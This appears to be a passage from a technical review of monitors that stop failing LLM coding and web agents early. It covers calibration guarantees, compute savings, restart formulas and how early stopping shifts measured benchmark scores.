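The best time to stop differs between agents. In the crafting game TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUC of 0.86 after the first round. In the simulated shop WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B had an AUC of 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third. An early stop saves more compute, but it wastes successes if the signal is still weak. Ruan and colleagues therefore search for the best way to divide the permitted false aborts among the rounds:

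1. Give each of the six rounds a survival target of 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% switches the check off. There are $6^6$ = 46,656 such allocations.
2. For each allocation, use one set of tasks to find thresholds whose Clopper-Pearson bounds meet the targets.
3. Simulate all six checks on a different set of tasks, and measure how many successes survive the whole sequence and how much compute it saves.
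4. Among the allocations that beat the overall survival target by at least 2 percentage points, keep the one that saves the most. If none qualifies, let every run finish.
5. If a formal guarantee is needed, freeze the chosen cascade, run it on fresh data, and compute one Clopper-Pearson bound for the survival of whole runs. Use the cascade only if this bound meets the overall target.

The last step is necessary because the best of 46,656 candidates will look good partly by luck. In one trial with a 97% target, the chosen allocation spared every success in the search data but only 95.7% of them in the test data. Fresh data remove this problem no matter how many candidates the search tried, because the cascade is fixed before they are used.

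The table shows the share of generated tokens that the cascade saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks. Each row is based on 800 runs.

| Environment | Model | Best single check, 90% survival | Cascade, 90% survival | Cascade, 95% survival |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
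| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

These models are small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the text environments allow at most 20 rounds, so the results are weak evidence about a frontier model that works on a program for 100 steps. The savings figures also exclude input tokens, running time and money.

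The savings in the table also lack the formal guarantee. They were obtained with the 2-point safety margin, which usually keeps survival at or above the target, but not always. In a separate test on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, survival fell below the target in 6 to 12 of 20 splits without a margin and in 1 to 4 with it, depending on the target. At the 95% target, the margin reduced savings by about ten percentage points.

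When successes are scarce, the cascade stops few runs early. In the household simulation ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, and the cascade saved 2% to 4% of the compute. Letting most runs continue is sensible when there are few successes, but it means the cascade saves least for an agent that wastes most of its compute on failures.

### How many successes a guarantee needs

Suppose the fresh data contain $n$ successful runs and the monitor stops none of them. If the true survival rate is $\rho$, the chance of such a perfect result is $\rho^n$. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

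$$\rho^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=0.05^{1/n}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the smallest sample that can certify a given survival rate:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\rho}.$$

A 98% survival target requires 149 successes with no false aborts, and a 99% target requires 299. One false abort raises either requirement by more than half.

| Survival rate to certify | Successes needed, no false abort | Successes needed, one false abort |
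|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A better monitor doesn't lower the numbers in the middle column, since showing that a monitor spares 98% of successful runs takes 149 successes even if the monitor never stops a run. These successes have to come from complete runs, so an agent with a 20% success rate needs about 745 runs to produce them. Even if monitoring uses no compute and saves 20% on each later run, it takes another 3,725 runs to save as much compute as the certification runs used, which is more than seven passes over SWE-bench Verified.

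The calculation assumes that the successes are independent. Eight successful runs of the same task provide less evidence than eight successes on different tasks, because a monitor that is wrong about one of them will probably be wrong about the others. Gao therefore counts each group of related runs as one unit. In tests with a web-browsing agent, this left only 23 units for calibration, too few to support a limit of even 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms.

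### Betting that a run will fail

Another approach to repeated checks treats the evidence as a gambler's money. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. A monitor can use it by placing bets that are fair if the run is going to succeed and profitable if it is going to fail. If it stops a run when the money reaches $1/\alpha$ times the starting amount, the false-abort rate is at most $\alpha$, however many checks there are. (Confidence sequences, which let an evaluator look at the results after every repeated attempt, rest on the same idea.)

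Ideally, the money at each step would equal the probability of the scores so far in a failed run, divided by their probability in a successful one. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and bets based on estimates may not be fair. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues found that a version of the $1/\alpha$ rule with estimated probabilities stopped 41% of successes when the limit was 40%. They then kept the estimated ratio but set the threshold from the highest values in successful runs. This stopped 31% of successes and 78% of failures. The same calibration applied to the monitor's raw scores stopped only 12% of successes, but also only 36% of failures. So the calibration kept the error within the limit, and the betting ratio made the monitor catch more failures. (A limit of 40% is of course far looser than most evaluators would accept.)

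*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to simple warning signs. Its method builds a monitor from a pool of 5,356 yes-or-no conditions on the run so far. The monitor it chose for a coding agent has seven rules. One gives a warning if the last 50 steps contain at least eight repeated actions that failed, and another gives a warning if, eight steps ago, the agent had made fewer than three edits.

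Let $X_s$ be 1 if any rule gives a warning at step $s$, and 0 otherwise. The evidence after $t$ steps is

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}},$$

where $p_0$ is a reference rate of warnings and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets. In the experiment, $p_0$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ about 0.328. A step with a warning then multiplies the evidence by 1.065, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.768, which cancels about four warnings. The monitor may stop a run from step 50 onwards, once the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$ = 100. Even if there is a warning at every step, this doesn't happen until step 73.

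The reference rate is so high because warnings are common in successful runs too. From step 50 on, the share of steps so far with a warning never rose above 68% in 31 of the 34 successful training runs. It never fell below 88% in at least 59 of the 146 failed runs. The reference rate is halfway between 68% and 88%.

The guaranteed limit on the false-abort rate, the share of successful runs that the monitor stops, is higher than the chosen $\alpha$ of 1%. Suppose that in at least 90% of successful runs, the average chance of a warning, given what has happened so far, stays at or below $p_0$. Then the false-abort rate is at most 11%. Of this, 10 points cover successful runs whose average chance of a warning exceeds $p_0$, and 1 point, $\alpha$, covers runs that reach the threshold by bad luck. But the rules and the reference rate come from the training runs, so the full bound adds terms for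 the size of that sample and for how much the learned rules would change with different runs. With 34 successes, the simplified formula in *Learn then Bet* can't give a 95%-confidence limit below about 36%, even if the rules were perfectly stable.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 further runs of the small model Ministral 3 8B on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues. The monitor saved 34.5% of the tokens by stopping 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Its false-abort rate, the share of successful runs it stopped, was therefore 13.6%, compared with 2.9% in training. Because this rate is based on only 22 runs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true rate is about 32%. Among the runs that the monitor let finish, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs. This increase doesn't mean the agent improved, since the number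 of successes fell from 22 to 19.

The monitor could not distinguish between two of the stopped runs, although one would have failed and the other would have succeeded. In the first, the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file. In the second, the agent corrected a default file permission at step 19 and a test confirmed the new behaviour at step 28, though later test commands ran into configuration errors. Both runs had a warning at every step up to 73, so the monitor's evidence was identical and no threshold could have separated them.

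### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Chen and colleagues allow runs to depend on one another, but still require that old and new successes be interchangeable. A new model that pauses longer before its first edit, or a new scaffold that changes how errors look, can push successful runs over the old threshold. Ruan and colleagues state that such a shift requires refreshing the probes, thresholds and overall control with new labeled runs. They did not test whether a cascade works on a model it wasn't calibrated for. Wang and colleagues' monitor works on other models without retraining, but they set a new threshold for each model.

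This is a problem for evaluators, who usually want to test a new agent. To renew the guarantee, they need complete runs by that agent, which they had hoped to avoid. Shi and colleagues instead fix their thresholds in advance and test them on one agent at a time, using a monitor trained on the others. This measures the error on agents the monitor hadn't seen, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error for the next one.

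Gao's AgentDojo test shows that the guarantee can fail even without a change of model. The agent, code and thresholds stayed the same, and only the tasks differed between calibration and testing. A threshold with a certified false-alarm limit of 8.9% produced false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If both sets of cases had come from the same population, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%. These alarms were meant to catch unsafe actions rather than wasted runs, but calibration for either purpose assumes that the two sets come from the same population.

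A limit on the average can also hide large differences between kinds of task. Suppose 90% of an agent's successes are on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, and the monitor stops 2% of the easy successes and 32% of the hard ones. The overall false-abort rate is

$$0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times 32\%=5\%.$$

The monitor meets a 5% limit on false alarms while stopping nearly a third of the runs that would have succeeded on hard tasks. Gao's results may show the same pattern. One monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack, though that difference rests on only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks.

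An evaluator can set a separate threshold for each kind of task, but each threshold needs its own sample of successes. Certifying 95% survival on hard tasks alone requires at least 59 successes on them. An agent that solves one hard task in ten would need about 590 complete runs to produce that many.

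## How much compute does stopping save, and is a restart worth it?

On SWE-bench Verified, a good monitor that stops about one in twenty of the runs that would have succeeded saves 15% to 20% of all the tokens an agent uses. Each success then takes fewer tokens, but the agent solves fewer tasks. Restarting the stopped runs can recover the lost successes and sometimes add more, but it usually uses more tokens than stopping saved. Restarting helps only if a fresh attempt has a decent chance of succeeding on the tasks where the monitor tends to stop runs.

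### What counts as a saving

Let $s$ be the share of the total cost that stopping avoids, $m$ the monitor's own cost as a share of the same total, and $\varphi$ the false-abort rate. If stopped runs count as failures, the monitor multiplies the cost per success by

$$\frac{1-s+m}{1-\varphi}.$$

This is below 1 only if $s-m>\varphi$. A monitor that stops 5% of the runs that would have succeeded therefore has to save more than 5% of the total cost, net of its own cost. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet this condition as a monitor because its checks cost more than the runs.

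Most of the saving comes from long runs. If the scaffold resends the full history at every step, stopping a run of $n$ steps at step $k$ avoids about $1-(k/n)^2$ of its input tokens. If a monitor needs 20 steps of evidence, stopping a 100-step run at that point avoids 96% of its input tokens. Stopping a 25-step run there avoids 36%, and the full run uses only a sixteenth as many input tokens as the long one, so the absolute saving is about 43 times smaller. This is why Lin and colleagues saved almost nothing on the short runs of Search-R1.

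Published percentages also have different denominators. Lin and colleagues report savings of 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. A 50% saving on failed runs is 20% of all tokens if those runs use 40% of the total, and 45% if they use 90%. Pham and colleagues use another denominator, the wasted energy they measure.

The saving also depends on which tokens are counted. Ruan and colleagues count only the tokens the agent generates, which grow in proportion to the number of steps. Stopping at step 70 of 100 avoids about 30% of the generated tokens but 51% of the input tokens. Their best saving of 60.2% therefore can't be compared with a saving in total tokens.

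### FailFast: a small monitor trained on test progress

Wang and colleagues tested whether a trained monitor saves more compute than a step limit that stops the same share of runs that would have succeeded. The monitor, FailFast, is built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the task description, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code.

They ran each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 11 times and divided the tasks into 350 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. All runs of a task stayed in the same group. The test results come from five runs of each test task, or 500 runs per agent.

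Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on the final results of runs and on a measure of progress. To measure progress, they replayed the agent's commands, extracted the unfinished patch after each edit and ran the benchmark's tests on it. The monitor learned to estimate the share of originally failing tests that the patch had fixed so far. It also learned from pairs of prefixes, one from a successful run and one from a failed run of the same task at a similar stage, which should make it rely less on the task's difficulty. During a live run, the monitor receives only text and has no access to the hidden tests.

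Training the monitor on progress helped most when the limit on false aborts was strict. In one comparison on Qwen3.5-9B's runs, it raised the catch rate from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% target false-abort rate, but slightly lowered it at a 25% target. A larger monitor with 4 billion parameters was generally no better than the small one.

FailFast combines its failure score, its estimate of test progress and the step number, and it never stops a run before step 20. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeds in 66.6% of the test runs when none are stopped early. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, with every stopped run treated as a failure.

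| Target false-abort rate | Failures caught | Tokens saved | Saved by step count alone | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 30.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% | 63.4% | −16% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 28.0% | 22.1% | 60.0% | −20% |
| 15% | 58.1% | 37.5% | 26.1% | 56.8% | −27% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 49.0% | 33.7% | 50.6% | −33% |

At the 5% target, FailFast stopped 67 of the 500 runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. That leaves 317 successes out of the original 333. The agent used 79.6% of the tokens to get 95.2% of the successes, so each success cost

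$$\frac{0.796}{0.952}\approx 0.84$$

times as much as before. The monitor itself adds an estimated 0.1% to 0.6% to the compute, too little to change the result.

Compute per success keeps falling as the limit on lost successes gets looser, so a deployer using only that measure would choose the 25% target and lose almost a quarter of the successes. The compute saved per lost success is a more informative measure. At the 5% target, the monitor saves as much compute as about 6.4 average runs use for each success it loses. Going from 5% to 25% saves only about 2.2 more runs' worth of compute for each additional success lost.

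The same monitor also saved tokens on three other agents:

| Agent | Saved at 5% target | Step count alone | Saved at 25% target | Step count alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.9% | 50.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6% | 10.0% | 32.3% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 12.0% | 37.1% | 30.2% |

FailFast saves more compute than a step limit on every agent, but the step limit achieves more than half of that saving without a model. On Qwen3.5-9B at the 5% target, both rules caught 34.7% of failures, and FailFast saved more because it caught them earlier.

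These figures leave out the compute used to build the monitor. The training tasks alone took 3,850 complete runs. If a team made those runs only to train a monitor that saves 20.4%, it would need almost 19,000 further runs to break even, or about 38 passes over SWE-bench Verified. A team that already has logs of old runs can train on those instead. Fewer runs may also be enough, since a monitor trained on three runs per task caught 29.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures at the 5% target, compared with 30.5% for the full version.

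### Stopping when the patch is finished

Some of the largest savings come from stopping work that is no longer needed. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost of three coding agents by 19% to 55%, averaging 32%, while the success rate fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The EET method keeps short summaries of issues the agent has already solved. When a new issue arrives, EET finds the most similar summary and gives it to the agent. After each edit and each test run, the agent rates its confidence that the current patch is sufficient, and it stops if the rating exceeds 90 out of 100. Two of the agents normally write several candidate patches and then choose one. For these, a rating above 90 also cancels the remaining candidates. A rating below 40 cancels them too, on the grounds that the issue is probably too hard.

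Most of the saving for Agentless and Trae Agent comes from writing fewer candidate patches. Agentless normally writes four patches per issue, and EET reduced this to about 2 on solved issues and 2.7 on unsolved ones. Trae Agent normally writes three, and EET reduced this to between 2.1 and 2.5. The work on each patch changed much less. With GPT-5-mini, Trae Agent made 36.1 calls per patch instead of 36.2 on solved issues, and 39.9 instead of 44.7 on unsolved ones. Mini-SWE-Agent, which writes only one patch, had the smallest saving, about 19%.

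(Guo and colleagues put the share of issues with early termination at 11.3% on average. That figure must leave out many of the cancelled patches. If only 14% of Agentless's issues had ended early, the average could not have fallen below 3.5 patches.)

EET loses so few successes because the agent has a patch to submit when it stops. The benchmark can test that patch, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the outcome. A run that FailFast stops at step 30 may have nothing worth testing. Patches with a confidence rating above 90 passed between 64% and 93% of the time, depending on the agent and model, and more work might have fixed some of the patches that failed.

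Without the summaries, EET cut Trae Agent's cost by 58.9% but lowered its success rate by 10.4 points. A fixed limit on turns saved 41.4% but lowered the success rate by an average of 10.7 points. Because the summaries also help the agent solve issues, an evaluator who uses EET is testing a somewhat different agent. This help probably explains why Agentless's success rate rose by 7 to 8 points.

### When a restart pays

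A deployer can spend the saved compute on a fresh attempt. Whether this raises the success rate depends on four probabilities, which Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, combine into one formula. For a given task and a given moment in the run:

- $q$ is the probability that the current run succeeds if it continues.
- $p$ is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds with the budget that remains.
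- $\tau$ is the monitor's catch rate.
- $\varphi$ is its false-abort rate.

A correct alarm happens with probability $(1-q)\tau$. It replaces a certain failure with a chance $p$ of success, so it adds $(1-q)\tau p$ to the success rate. A false alarm happens with probability $q\varphi$. It replaces a certain success with an attempt that fails with probability $1-p$, which costs $q\varphi(1-p)$. The change in the success rate is

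$$G=(1-q)\tau p-q\varphi(1-p).$$

If a run has an even chance of success, and the alarm is right 90% of the time both for runs that would fail and for runs that would succeed, then $q=0.5$, $\tau=0.9$, $\varphi=0.1$ and $G=0.5p-0.05$. With this same alarm, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt can't succeed ($p=0$), makes no difference at $p=0.1$, and raises it by 35 points at $p=0.8$.

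Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a gain:

$$p>\frac{q\varphi}{(1-q)\tau+q\varphi}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of alarms that are false, so a restart is worthwhile if a fresh attempt succeeds more often than the alarm is wrong. Even with a perfect alarm, restarting can't gain more than $(1-q)p$, because a gain requires both a run that would fail and a fresh attempt that would succeed.

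The formula assumes that the restart begins from the task's original state, that its result is independent of the first run for a given task, and that monitoring uses none of the budget. It applies to one task at a time.

### The same cutoff on two models

Jain and Vedam also tested restarts on 19 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the SymPy library, with 194 runs in all. An evaluator outside the agent's workspace ran the hidden tests after every action, so the researchers knew when each run first reached a correct solution.

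In the first 70 runs, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted seven tasks five times, with a limit of 30 model calls per run. Jain and Vedam used the recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if the agent had given up after 16 calls and started again with the remaining 14. Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.86% to 85.14%, while DeepSeek's would have fallen from 68.57% to 26.29%.

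A cutoff stops every run that is still going, so $\tau=\varphi=1$ and the formula reduces to $G=p-q$. DeepSeek works in many small steps, and 27 of its 35 runs were unfinished at call 16. On five of the seven tasks, it never reached a solution within 14 calls, so a fresh attempt had almost no chance of succeeding, while the old run often had a good chance. Luna usually finished within 12 calls, and only six of its runs were still going at the cutoff.

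Luna's gain came from one of those six unfinished runs. Luna's other four runs on that task had succeeded quickly, so a fresh attempt had an estimated 80% chance of success. The unfinished run was one of five on one of seven tasks, so the gain is 1/5 × 1/7 × 80% = 2.29%. The other five unfinished runs were all on a task that Luna never solved.

The gain did not reappear on new tasks. On seven of them, all 35 of Luna's runs succeeded by call 15, so the cutoff never applied. On five harder ones, only one of 25 runs succeeded, at call 23, and the cutoff would have stopped it. Over all 19 tasks, the cutoff changed Luna's success rate by −0.21 points, with an interval from −4.21 to 2.53. The tasks are few and come from one library, and a fixed cutoff is much cruder than a trained monitor. Still, DeepSeek's loss is far too large to be noise, and only the model had changed.

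Restarting is much safer after a run has clearly broken down. In a further test with 60 calls per run, 17 of 20 runs ended because the agent had sent three invalid tool calls in a row. A run that has ended cannot succeed, so $q=0$ and a restart can only help. Using the leftover calls for restarts raised the estimated success rate on these hard tasks from 5% to 9%.

### Keeping the old edits

RestartSmart, the second half of Wang and colleagues' system, restarts each stopped run with a full budget and offers the new attempt the old edits as an optional patch. Wang and colleagues compared this with a cold restart, which begins with nothing from the first attempt. At the 25% target false-abort rate, using a monitor trained on each agent's own runs, the results were:

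| Agent | No monitor | Cold restart | With old edits | Extra tokens, cold | Extra tokens, with edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | +12.1% | +39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | +18.2% | +43.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | +9.8% | +36.9% |

The formula explains why the cold restart helped Qwen3.6-27B so little. FailFast stopped 194 runs, of which 80 would have succeeded, so 41.2% of its alarms were false. The cold restarts succeeded 81 times (41.8%), so the agent gained one success in 500 runs and used 18.2% more tokens.

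In the formula, $p$ should be the success rate of fresh attempts on the tasks where the alarm goes off. This is lower than the agent's overall success rate because stopped runs are disproportionately on hard tasks. The cold restart succeeded 72.5% of the time when the stopped run would have succeeded, but only 20.2% of the time when it would have failed. Using the overall success rate of 66.6% as $p$ predicts a gain of almost 10 points, far more than restarting achieved.

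Keeping the edits improved both figures. The new attempts lost 7 of the 80 would-be successes and recovered 33 of the 114 failures, for a net gain of 26. Part of the improvement probably comes from stopping less abruptly. After an alarm, RestartSmart waits for the agent to make another edit and then go five steps without editing, so a run that was about to succeed can often finish its patch. When Wang and colleagues took the edits right after the alarm, the share of would-be successes lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

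The 26 extra successes used as much compute as 219 average runs, or more than 8 runs each, while an ordinary success takes 1.5. The advantage over a cold restart is statistically clear only for Qwen3.6-27B, and could be due to chance for the other two agents.

The agent's freedom to reject the old edits may matter. Jain and Vedam tried a related method on four hard tasks, clearing the conversation when the agent got stuck but leaving all its edits in place. None of the 20 runs succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 56.7%. With so few successes, this is only weak evidence against making the agent keep its old edits.

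### Bad runs or hard tasks?

Suppose a restart has the same chance of success as the original run, so that $p=q$. The formula becomes

$$G=p(1-p)(\tau-\varphi).$$

The gain then depends on whether the monitor can distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task. If it only detects hard tasks, then $\tau=\varphi$ within each task and restarting gains nothing. Restarting often produces a loss in this case, because the first attempt has used part of the budget, which leaves $p$ below $q$.

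*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that predict a run's result after its first 20,000 tokens. It used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and scaffold, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. One monitor was an adapted version of FailFast, trained on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. On such pairs from new tasks, its AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing, and simpler monitors did no better.

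They then simulated restarts with a shared budget of 75,000 tokens. A run stopped at 20,000 tokens left 55,000 for its replacement, which they drew from the other recorded runs of the same task. Stopping the worst-scoring half of the runs lowered the success rate by 4.6 to 8.1 points, depending on the setting. Continuing gave more successes for fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of the 224 cases across all the budgets and thresholds they tried.

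Restarts guided by the monitor beat random restarts by up to 1.98 points, even though the monitor couldn't rank runs of the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that nearly all of this difference came from which tasks it restarted. The monitor stopped more runs on hard tasks, where there were fewer successes to lose. Choosing which runs to restart within a task contributed between −0.11 and 0.24 points.

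These results conflict with Wang and colleagues' less than they seem to. RestartSmart gives the new attempt a full budget, while here the two attempts share one. FailFast can also use evidence from later in a run, whereas these monitors judged every run at the same early point. In the largest of the four data sets, the AUC within tasks rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

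Some runs would be better off restarted. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, resumed failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B many times from different steps and counted how often the agent succeeded. For 30 failed runs, they found a step after which a fresh start looked clearly better than continuing. In 240 fresh starts with the remaining budget, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, while it would have succeeded 26% of the time by continuing. These points came early, at step 7 on average.

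Finding them took an average of 331 partial runs for each failed run, so the method is impractical and only measures how much good information would help. In simulations, restarting instead at the step a large model identified as the agent's first mistake lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points.

Few tasks can benefit from a restart. Shen and colleagues ran 150 tasks eight times each. The agent solved 77 every time, 28 never, and only 21 between two and six times. When the agent always or never solves a task, its success rate $p$ is 1 or 0, so $p(1-p)=0$ and no monitor can make a restart useful.

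### Accurate predictors that do harm

The same problem arises when a monitor interrupts the agent without restarting it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. On HotpotQA questions, these interventions lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.0% in one version and to similar levels in the others. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost 0 to 4 percentage points.

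Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly on its own, 51% when the monitor intervened, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but random. So most of the damage came from the interruption itself. Almost all of this damage occurred in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and the interruption made it change course. Even with perfect knowledge of which runs would fail, intervening would have raised the success rate only to 64.7%.

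Let $r$ be the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

$$(1-q)r-qd.$$

Jain and Vedam's formula is the special case in which the intervention is a clean restart, with $r=\tau p$ and $d=\varphi(1-p)$. Both $r$ and $d$ depend on how the agent responds to the intervention as well as on the monitor, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. In a pilot on the household tasks of ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with $r=12\%$ and $d=56\%$. These rates predict a gain of about 4.5 points, but the best version gained 2.8 points in the full test on 202 tasks.

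By the same formula, an intervention that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one, which has more successes to lose. In *When Agents go Astray*, feedback from a second model during the run raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 40.0% to 50.6%. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the method, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 48.2% to 52.4%, but the stronger Qwen3.6-27B fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Both Qwen changes fall just short of clear statistical significance.

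## How does early stopping change the measured success rate?

If evaluators record every stopped run as a failure, the measured success rate falls by the true rate times the false-abort rate. If they record predicted outcomes instead, the measured rate can rise or fall, depending on whether more failures are wrongly recorded as successes or more successes as failures. Using predictions from the monitor EarlyEval shifted agents' scores by only one to two percentage points on average, with some agents gaining and others losing. A monitor trained on older agents may be least accurate for the new agents that evaluators most want to test.

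### Three ways to record a stopped run

Let $\theta$ be the agent's true success rate within the benchmark's normal limits, and $\varphi$ the false-abort rate. If stopped runs count as failures, a stop makes no difference to a run that would have failed anyway. A share $\varphi$ of the would-be successes turn into failures, so the measured rate is $\theta(1-\varphi)$ and the error is

$$-\theta\varphi.$$

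Stopping runs that would have succeeded lowers the measured success rate, and the drop is larger for agents that succeed more often. A monitor that stops 5% of these runs (a 5% false-abort rate) lowers the measured rate by 4.5 points for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and by 1 point for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. The number of failures the monitor catches doesn't affect the size of the drop.

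Evaluators could also leave stopped runs out of the calculation. That usually raises the score, because most of the runs they leave out are failures. With a catch rate of $\tau$, the measured rate is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varphi)}{1-\theta\varphi-(1-\theta)\tau}.$$

In the earlier example of 60 successes and 40 failures, the monitor stopped 3 successes and 20 failures. Of the 77 runs that finished, 57 succeeded, so the agent's success rate would appear to be 74% instead of 60%.

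The third way is to record the imputed outcome, meaning the result the monitor predicts. The error is then the share of all runs wrongly credited minus the share wrongly failed. Let $C_S$ be the share of runs that the monitor stops as successes, and $P_S$ the share of those stops that are right (their precision). Let $C_F$ and $P_F$ be the same quantities for runs stopped as failures. The error is

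$$C_S(1-P_S)-C_F(1-P_F).$$

Suppose the monitor in the example also stops 25 runs as certain successes, and 2 of them would have failed. The recorded success rate is then 60 − 3 + 2 = 59%, which is only one point too low even though five results are wrong.

### How EarlyEval works

EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, is a monitor for people who evaluate agents. It learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark and, where available, the reference solutions. In one of their examples, an agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with backslashes. It made the correct one-line edit at step 23 of 45 and spent the rest of the run testing it. If the scaffold resends the full history at every step, stopping at step 23 would have saved about three quarters of the input tokens without changing the result.

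At each step, EarlyEval describes the run so far with up to 517 numbers, in three families:

- Behaviour (115 numbers): counts of edits, searches and tests, the step at which each kind of event first happened, repeated actions, the types of error so far, and whether the number of failing tests is going down.
- Text (320 numbers): compressed word statistics from the task description, the agent's actions and the environment's replies.
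- Reference solution (82 numbers): the size of the correct patch, and how far the files, functions and tests the agent has touched overlap with those in the patch.

Two classifiers made of gradient-boosted trees, the type of predictor that AgentStop uses, read these numbers. One predicts success and the other predicts failure. Shi and colleagues trained both on every prefix of every training run, labeled with the run's final result, and weighted the prefixes so that long runs didn't count for more than short ones. They then used separate data to convert the raw scores into probabilities. EarlyEval stops a run as soon as either probability reaches its threshold, and records that classifier's prediction as the result. If neither does, the agent continues. (Since the two training targets are exact opposites, a single classifier with a high and a low threshold would presumably do much the same.)

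The data are 21,678 completed runs on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified accounts for 7,805 runs by 16 models, all using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, accounts for 6,757 runs by 37 combinations of model and scaffold. Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that require many different tools, accounts for 7,116 runs by 22 models. Only SWE-bench Verified has public reference solutions, so on TerminalBench and Toolathlon EarlyEval used only the two families of numbers that don't require them.

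Shi and colleagues simulated the arrival of a new agent by holding out one agent at a time, training on the rest, and replaying the held-out agent's runs. On TerminalBench, the training data would still have included runs by the same model in other scaffolds and by other models in the same scaffold. They therefore ran two stricter tests there, one that excluded all training runs by the same model and one that excluded all training runs in the same scaffold.

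### Savings and average errors

The table shows the results at the thresholds Shi and colleagues recommend. The average shift is the mean size of the change in an agent's success rate, whether up or down.

| Test | Threshold | Stopped as successes (precision) | Stopped as failures (precision) | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 20.4% (93.9%) | 14.4% (96.7%) | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
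| TerminalBench, unseen model | 0.90 | 1.6% (82.7%) | 19.3% (89.4%) | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen scaffold | 0.85 | 6.2% (69.0%) | 11.2% (91.8%) | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 0.0% | 27.6% (96.6%) | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |

The success classifier is reliable only on SWE-bench Verified, so Shi and colleagues used the failure classifier alone to rank agents on TerminalBench and Toolathlon. With this setup, the predictions were right for 89% to 97% of stopped runs. The Spearman correlation between the rankings with and without stopping (1 means an identical order) was 0.991 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.959 and 0.994 in the two TerminalBench tests, and 0.994 on Toolathlon.

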